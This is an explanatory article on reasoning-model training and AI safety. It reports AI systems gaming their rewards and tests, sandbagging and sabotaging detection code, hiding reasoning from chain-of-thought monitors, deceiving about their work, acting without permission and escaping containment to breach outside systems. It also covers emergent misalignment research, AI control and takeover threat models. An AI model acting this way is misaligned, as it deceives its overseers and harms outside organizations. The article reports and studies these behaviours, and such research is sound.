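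Developers also hope to automate the research itself. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and Anthropic projects that in 2027 systems like Claude will be able to autonomously make breakthroughs that would otherwise take years. SemiAnalysis expects that reaching these goals will take a lot more data and task-building.

### Would learning from experience remove the need for people?

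David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI should rely far less on human judgment. In what they call the "era of experience", an agent would keep learning throughout its life, not just within short, separate conversations, and its rewards would come mainly from the effects of its actions. An expert who scores a research plan has to guess whether it will work and may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, whereas an agent that carries out the plan can learn from the result. They believe today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for this.

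They also think it could make AI safer. As The Decoder summarizes their case, an agent in constant contact with the world could detect unintended effects and change its behavior, and feedback from users could improve its rewards. An agent meant to make someone fitter might begin by maximizing their daily steps. If the user complained of sore knees, the reward could be adjusted to account for that. Some progress would also have to wait for real-world tests such as medical trials, which take time however capable the agent is.

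Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning this kind of agent, agrees that such systems could acquire superhuman abilities, but he objects that Silver and Sutton have not explained how to make an agent want what its designers want. A reward may favor behavior that nobody intended. Even if the reward is right, the agent chooses among plans by its own learned estimate of their value, which may be wrong in a new situation. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who avoid addictive drugs, even though the drugs would be rewarding, because they have learned to value other things. A similar failure to pursue the reward could be much less welcome to the designer of an AI.

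Developers currently deal with such problems by watching what an agent does, changing the reward or the environment, and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems. It would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to foresee and avoid the correction, perhaps by behaving well while people were watching. Changing the reward afterward would not help if the agent had already copied itself somewhere its developers could not reach.

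He also warns against being reassured by how well today's language models behave. They learn much of their behavior by imitating human text, which includes a lot of ordinary kindness. An agent that learned almost everything from rewards would lack that starting point, and he thinks it would be indifferent to people unless its reward gave it a reason to care.

How far this applies to current reasoning models depends on where their behavior comes from. R1-Zero got far more information from human text than from its rewards, so it is very different from the agent Byrnes describes. Present methods of correction also seem to be improving. Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to gaming their rewards over the previous year, though the people they interviewed still considered it a top concern. An agent could be very useful and still pursue aims its developers would reject, as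 long as those aims rarely affected the work they checked. This weakens one reply to Byrnes, which is that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway because an agent that cheats on its tasks is of limited use.

Byrnes has the stronger case on the safety of Silver and Sutton's proposal. User feedback can correct an agent only when users notice that something is wrong, and delays in medicine would not slow an agent that works entirely in software. His prediction of a sudden failure rests on argument rather than experiment. He thinks a solution probably exists, but says nobody has one yet. Silver and Sutton's approach would also still depend on human supervision, because people provide the feedback that is supposed to correct the rewards.

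## What do models learn when only a machine checks their work?

Byrnes worries mainly about agents nobody has built yet, but today's models already engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. DeepSeek saw it when R1 exploited a learned model that scored helpfulness. It also happens when a program assigns the reward, because a model that writes code can often interfere with the check.

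### How a rare shortcut spreads

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty function. A computer runs the tests and counts the attempt as a success if the run ends without an error. The model could repair the function, or it could add a line that ends the program before the tests compare anything. Ending the program early would count as a success, but the function would still be broken. OpenAI's auditors found that some benchmark tests accepted incomplete fixes. Ending the program early is worse, because the model has not tried to do the task at all.

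If one of eight attempts is a real repair, one takes the shortcut and six fail, GRPO gives the repair and the shortcut an advantage of +1.73 each and each failure −0.58. The seven attempts without the shortcut average −0.25 because six of them failed. Training therefore makes the shortcut more likely and attempts without it, taken together, slightly less likely.

Over many updates, even a very rare shortcut can take over. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, the shortcut always works, and the model starts by taking it in 1% of attempts. The speed depends on the training settings, but say each round doubles the odds that the model takes the shortcut:

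| Rounds of training | Attempts that take the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that repair the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 7% | 26% | 19% |
| 7 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 93% | 2% |

Anyone who watched only the pass rate would see a model that was getting much better at programming.

The example holds the honest success rate at 20%, but real training would raise it too. If honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, the shortcut would have little advantage. Shortcuts should therefore spread fastest on problems the model can't solve. The model also has to produce the shortcut by chance before training can reinforce it, but long runs give it many chances. At R1-Zero's rate of 512 attempts per step, a shortcut that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about every 20 steps.

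*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a reward they could cheat and tracked whether they were really solving the problems. Two of the Qwen models that learned to cheat began doing so as their real performance leveled off, and two others began as it fell. That timing fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether stalled progress led to the cheating or the cheating displaced honest work. The cheating also carried over to other coding problems, though less often on the harder ones.

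ImpossibleBench measures cheating more cleanly because its coding tasks come with tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in coding environments with exploitable tests. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of ImpossibleBench tasks not used in training.

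### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that a model that learns to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave more broadly (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). Broad misbehavior that follows from narrow training is called "emergent misalignment". It is a more serious problem than cheating alone, which developers could address by patching the tests.

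They started with a pretrained model and made sure it knew about three hacks. One ends the program early, one returns an object that counts as equal to anything, and one changes a file that controls how the tests run. In one version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that described the hacks, and in another they put the descriptions in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to the hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with the same three hacks.

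The model learned to cheat, as expected. But it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful plans, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

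The likely explanation lies in what the model had learned from human writing, where people who cheat when they know they shouldn't often do other bad things too. Training that makes knowing cheating more likely may also make the rest of that character more likely. The remedies fit this explanation, and three of them worked:

- Preventing the cheating removed the source of the problem.
- Safety training helped when it covered a wide range of situations. With ordinary chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.
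- Inoculation prompting told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

The third remedy is to write instructions that allow the shortcut, so that taking it is no longer evidence of bad character. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs is following the rules of the game and has no reason to become a liar elsewhere.

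The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks instead of waiting for it to discover them, and chose environments where the hacks would work. Golechha and colleagues consider giving the model this knowledge fairly realistic, because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's pretraining text. A bigger difficulty is that outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's environments, so they can only test whether something similar happens with other models.

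The results of those tests vary:

| Study | Models | Learned to cheat? | Wider misbehavior? | Did inoculation prompting help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Yes | Yes, across the tests | Yes |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Yes, close to 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues | Two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models | Yes, when the prompt described the hacks | Inconsistent | Unclear |
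| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Little, with almost none of the most extreme kind | Not tested |

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misbehavior rose when the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. An inoculation prompt with the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" kept misbehavior about as low as in models that never cheated.

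The misbehavior that Golechha and colleagues found came largely from one test. In it, the model plays a trading assistant whose program will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation. One Olmo model framed a manager in 71% of runs but misbehaved in only 3% to 11% of runs on the other tests. Four studies with different models, environments and judges can't establish how often learning to cheat leads to broader misbehavior, but they do show that it doesn't always.

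Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. After reinforcement learning, however, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. On their scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated opinion of a behavior was therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on it.

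Written rules didn't offer much protection either. Before any training that rewarded cheating, Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The model still learned to cheat on ImpossibleBench, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded it for following the constitution in conversation. But outside coding, on simple written tasks with an obvious way to game the grading, the model with the constitution cheated about half as often as a model that hadn't been taught it.

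In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution reasoned that their rule against causing harm didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that the training was contrived, since it rewarded exactly the behavior they wanted to see. But they suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules could be one factor in recent incidents where models broke rules they knew.

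### When cheating decides the score

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

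METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
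| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success treats finding a flaw in the test as equal to doing the work. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and leaves the upper end of the interval above five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

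METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought. It says a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

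### Can people still read the reasoning?

METR's reassurance depends on people being able to see what a model is doing, and the chain of thought is often the easiest place to see it. Models sometimes write "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. But a reward for the final answer doesn't favor readable reasoning.

R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a harmless example. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, this may have happened because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. DeepSeek kept R1 to one language by adding a reward equal to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language.

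The team tested this reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned from R1's outputs. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores remained about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. The test measured only which language the model used, and a chain of thought written entirely in English can still leave out the real reason for an action.

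In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why a model's real reason often appears in its written reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Information moves upward through the layers, and a model can return a result to the bottom only by writing it as a token and processing that token. When a task requires a long enough chain of dependent steps, the model therefore has to write some of them down. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable, since training could remove it.

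Even on hard tasks, the architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text, not that people can understand that text. Models use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from human writing, and extensive reinforcement learning could weaken that habit. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

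### Why punishing bad thoughts can hide them

Khursheed and colleagues summarize a 2025 study in which OpenAI researchers found that reading a model's chain of thought caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks than watching its actions alone. But when the researchers trained a model with a penalty for thoughts that the monitor flagged as cheating, it learned to hide its intent from the monitor and kept cheating at a substantial rate.

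GRPO's arithmetic shows how this can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two cheat and mention it in their reasoning, one cheats without mentioning it, and five fail without cheating. If the reward depends only on the tests, all three cheating attempts get an advantage of +1.29. If a monitor also reads the reasoning and cancels the reward when cheating is mentioned, the two open cheats get −0.38, the same as the failed attempts, and the silent one gets +2.65, which roughly doubles the incentive to cheat silently.

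The penalty would work if the model always announced its cheating, because no cheating attempt would earn a reward. The OpenAI researchers found that mild training against the monitor could help. But longer training gives the model more chances to cheat without announcing it.

Less direct pressure may have similar effects. Korbak and colleagues note that a model often uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so training the answer to look good could also make the reasoning look good. Golechha and colleagues found a possible example without a monitor. With a stronger KL penalty, one Olmo model cheated about as often but mentioned it less in its reasoning. The model would work on an honest solution in its chain of thought and then submit a hack. The penalty may have kept the reasoning similar to the original model's while the rewards changed the final code. They compared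 only a few runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that some of the models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to see the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's analysis, which found no sign that the accident had damaged monitorability. The accident was still a lapse in a policy that METR had praised OpenAI for. DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 with a safety reward model that scored the reasoning along with the answer.

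### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict important properties of a model's behavior, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. Its earlier results were encouraging, since models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder. A smaller model that thought for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation. The title of another OpenAI post gives a second reason for optimism: *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

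OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. The accompanying system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

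Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows more about Astra's abilities than its tendencies. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

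That last figure would be more reassuring if monitorability had stayed the same, because fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, that monitors miss more of its misbehavior, or both. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but METR had warned about a similar situation two months earlier.

OpenAI's overview does not explain why monitorability fell. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This should let a model do more reasoning without text, if Korbak and colleagues' argument is right. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example, taking the technique further and building models whose reasoning nobody could read.

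### What developers can do

Closing the loopholes is the most direct remedy. When Jose and Stastny trained their model on the same problems with the vulnerabilities patched, it didn't learn to cheat or become more misaligned. But finding every loophole in thousands of environments is hard, especially when the model is better at finding them than the people who wrote the tests.

If some loopholes remain, developers can penalize the cheating they detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares such penalties with inoculation prompting on a small Qwen model that could overwrite its own tests. The best methods did about as well as training in an environment without the loophole. But any cheating the detector misses still earns the reward, as in the example with the silent cheat.

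Developers can at least hide the chain of thought from whatever calculates the reward and use it only for monitoring. Khursheed and colleagues did this, and their models' excuses for breaking the rules stayed visible. But on tasks based on real software projects, all three monitors they tried caught fewer hacks by the models with a constitution than by the one without. The models with a constitution seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

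Other checks don't depend on the chain of thought. ImpossibleBench can reveal cheating from the test results alone, because no honest attempt can pass. For ordinary tasks, a developer can keep a second set of tests that never affects the reward. If 90% of attempts pass the training tests but only 60% solve the problem, at least a third of the passes are false. The second set has to be good enough to distinguish real solutions from false passes, and people have to write or check it. OpenAI says that Astra's results underline the need for ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

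Any of these checks can lose value if developers use it to decide which models to keep. Korbak and colleagues warn that this can happen even if no reward depends on the chain of thought. A developer might read the chain of thought to find loopholes, patch them and train again. Over many rounds, cheating that doesn't show up in the chain of thought is the most likely to survive.

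## How do autonomy and capability change the threat models?

A model that cheats on a coding test does little harm if the test is all it can reach. Cheating matters more once the model can use the internet, run programs for hours and find weaknesses in other people's software. Safety researchers plan for this by writing threat models, each of which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which route, with which abilities and past which safeguards.

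### A chatbot in 2023 and an agent in 2026

A typical chatbot of 2023 might help someone break into a company's computers by explaining a known weakness or drafting a convincing email, but the person still has to choose the target, send the email and make use of any reply. An agent of 2026 can do much of that work itself. It might also break into a system while working for a user with no bad intentions, because doing so looks like a way to finish the task.

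| Part of the threat model | Chatbot, 2023 | Agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A person who wants dangerous help | The same person, or the model itself |
| Route | Text that a person acts on | Commands, code and messages that the model sends |
| Abilities | Explaining, drafting, writing short programs | Working for hours with tools, and finding flaws nobody knew about |
| Start of exposure | Release to the public | The first training run or test with tools |
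| Who can build one | A few companies with large budgets | Also groups that start from a free model and train it further |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, closing accounts | The same, plus isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the model |

The 2023 column still applies in 2026, since people still ask models for dangerous help. Researchers had worried about models causing harm by themselves long before 2023, but a chatbot without tools had very little opportunity to do so.

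### The model as the source of harm

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways GPT-6 Astra could cause serious damage through hacking. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorized actions without any malicious user. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests helps mainly in the first case. In the second case, the request may be harmless, so there is nothing to refuse, and the developer has to notice what the model does afterward.

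Persistence on long tasks gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It describes a model trained to keep working on difficult, open-ended problems. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The pass@k calculation can also give the chance of at least one unwanted action in a series. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unwanted, a test of 1,000 single actions would have only about a 10% chance of including one. An agent that takes 2,000 actions per task would take at least one unwanted action in about 18% of its tasks. Real actions aren't independent, since an agent that has started to break a rule may well continue, but the example shows why short tests can miss problems that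 occur in long tasks.

Many of the failures are less dramatic than an attack. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Another OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone unauthorized but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

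Neither case is a loss of control as a United Nations scientific panel uses the term. The panel means, according to Hindustan Times, a situation where people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. But IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He offered this forecast as part of a case for slowing down.

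### Exposure before release

A chatbot posed little risk to outsiders until the company released it, and developers' policies mostly reflected this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk process to models used outside the company, but only in some cases to models used internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned to test models during training as well. These tests measure what a model can do, but they can put outsiders at risk if the model has tools and the test environment is not properly isolated.

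On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came a few days later. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions, and that one attempt involved tricking a person into running malicious code. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be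 from 5% to 14%. This rate describes the institute's tests and can't be applied to ordinary use.

The clearest case of exposure during training came on September 20. An OpenAI research model was working on a training task in an environment that was supposed to restrict its internet access, but it gained enough access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed. No customer had used the model, so a threat model that began with release would not have covered this incident.

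Nobody has a reliable total for such incidents, partly because the published numbers count different things. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may turn out to be minor. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California's attorney general sued the company on November 16. According to Inc. Russia, his complaint mentions at least 80 incidents, some involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged these cases during an internal investigation. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and objects that the suit singles it out for a problem the whole industry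 shares. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Training is risky for two reasons. First, an agent makes many attempts. If it made about 5.3 million, as R1-Zero did, an action that occurred once in a million attempts would occur about five times. Second, developers know least about a model's behavior while it is still changing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company therefore relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's good behavior once it is in use.

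Before July, OpenAI's monitoring did not match that principle. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring concentrated on the runs the company considered most dangerous and did not cover all training and testing with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

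### Who else can build a reasoning model?

OpenAI can isolate, monitor or pause only the models it controls, and DeepSeek showed that reasoning training could be cheap for other developers too. Scientific American reports that R1's training cost the equivalent of $294,000. DeepSeek calculated this figure by pricing about 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the base model, which cost about $6 million. Reasoning training accounts for less than 5% of the combined cost of the base model and R1's training.

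An organization that already has a good base model could therefore add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars. Most don't need to, because DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025.

Copying the skill into a smaller model is even easier. DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models on the 800,000 samples it had collected for R1. This fine-tuning required no reinforcement learning or verifier. The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports that it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's score. Anyone with R1's weights can generate similar samples in another subject.

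Releasing a model's weights changes the threat model mainly by removing safeguards, such as the filter in DeepSeek's own service. If a developer later finds that a released model is dangerous, it can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The low price is weaker evidence about the most dangerous abilities. A small model that imitates R1's solutions to competition problems has not learned to break into a hardened computer system, and someone still has to supply the base model. The environments that developers now buy for training agents also cost far more than exam questions do. The $294,000 figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly last year's abilities can spread than of who can match the leading developers.

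### Does less labeling mean less time for safety work?

If models can learn without people writing solutions or ranking answers, developers may be able to improve them faster. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each model before the next arrives. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* says that reinforcement learning needs much less annotation than training on demonstrations, especially when rules supply the reward.

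Progress in 2026 was fast. OpenAI released its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability in February and gave Astra the next rating, "Critical", on September 1. Less than a month later, it had a candidate to succeed Astra. But other things could explain this speed, including more computing power, better base models and help from AI in writing code.

How much time a developer saves also depends on how long it spends waiting for human labels. If a new model takes 10 months to develop, including two months of waiting for labels, eliminating the labels would shorten the work to eight months and make progress 1.25 times as fast. If labeling happens alongside other work, eliminating it might save no time.

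There is also evidence that human input still limits progress. Training a model on its own votes tends to collapse, Absolute Zero's smallest model seemed to stop improving after a while, and developers are still paying experts to build and check more environments. AI could eventually take over enough research to remove this limit. But Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes an OpenAI statement that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", where RSI (recursive self-improvement) means AI systems developing their own successors.

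The case for a shorter safety timetable is therefore plausible but hard to separate from the general pace of AI development. Developers partly choose that pace. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it says were unrelated to any security incident.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

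- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Both conditions describe autonomy as well as skill. A model that needed an expert to guide each step might be very useful to a criminal without meeting either condition. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed that rating, making Astra the first model to receive it.

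Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in its training text. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and developed working attacks on both.

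Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers a different danger, help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold but could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced groups. The main concern there is still that a person will misuse the model, as it was with chatbots in 2023.

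A threshold only helps if crossing it triggers a response. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and trained the model to resist jailbreaks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. But a determined attacker can try more than once. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for patterns across a user's conversations, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker.

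### Pausing training

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability. The company had already interrupted some research after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

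The September 20 run took place under the tightened rules, so they were not enough. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Training resumed on October 1, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026, from Reuters).

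These pauses were short, but they gave engineers time to repair specific weaknesses. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring will also need ongoing computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The system is supposed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour, which is a long time for software that can send thousands of requests.

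### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case is meant to show that a run is safe enough before it starts, and pausing after an incident is a poor substitute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the idea to industries where accidents can be deadly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using them for decisions about model development, including training, as well as release.

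A safety case for a training run could argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that it couldn't get out, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it doesn't hold for a model at the Critical level. The developer then has to show that its isolation and monitoring would hold against a very skilled hacker, or that the model is trustworthy while training is still changing its behavior.

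OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because they probably can't yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

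Much of the guidance also concerns the training described in earlier sections. OpenAI recommends using agents and people to find faulty environments, so that models earn fewer rewards for cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, and that developers should store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal use and public release need separate rules. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

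Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, which is one reason to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers with access to a developer's internal models and systems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

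Inc. Russia describes another program, which will give Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, intermediate versions, training data, code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, including attempts by a model to hide what it is doing. But it can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Under such terms, a company could comply fully without letting Apollo study its most worrying training run.

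In December OpenAI went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers having to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company would base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

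perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of the actual next token)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it 25% has a perplexity of 4.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't reward better prediction of ordinary text, so R1-Zero and its base model could count as equally capable under a limit on perplexity alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published for it. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

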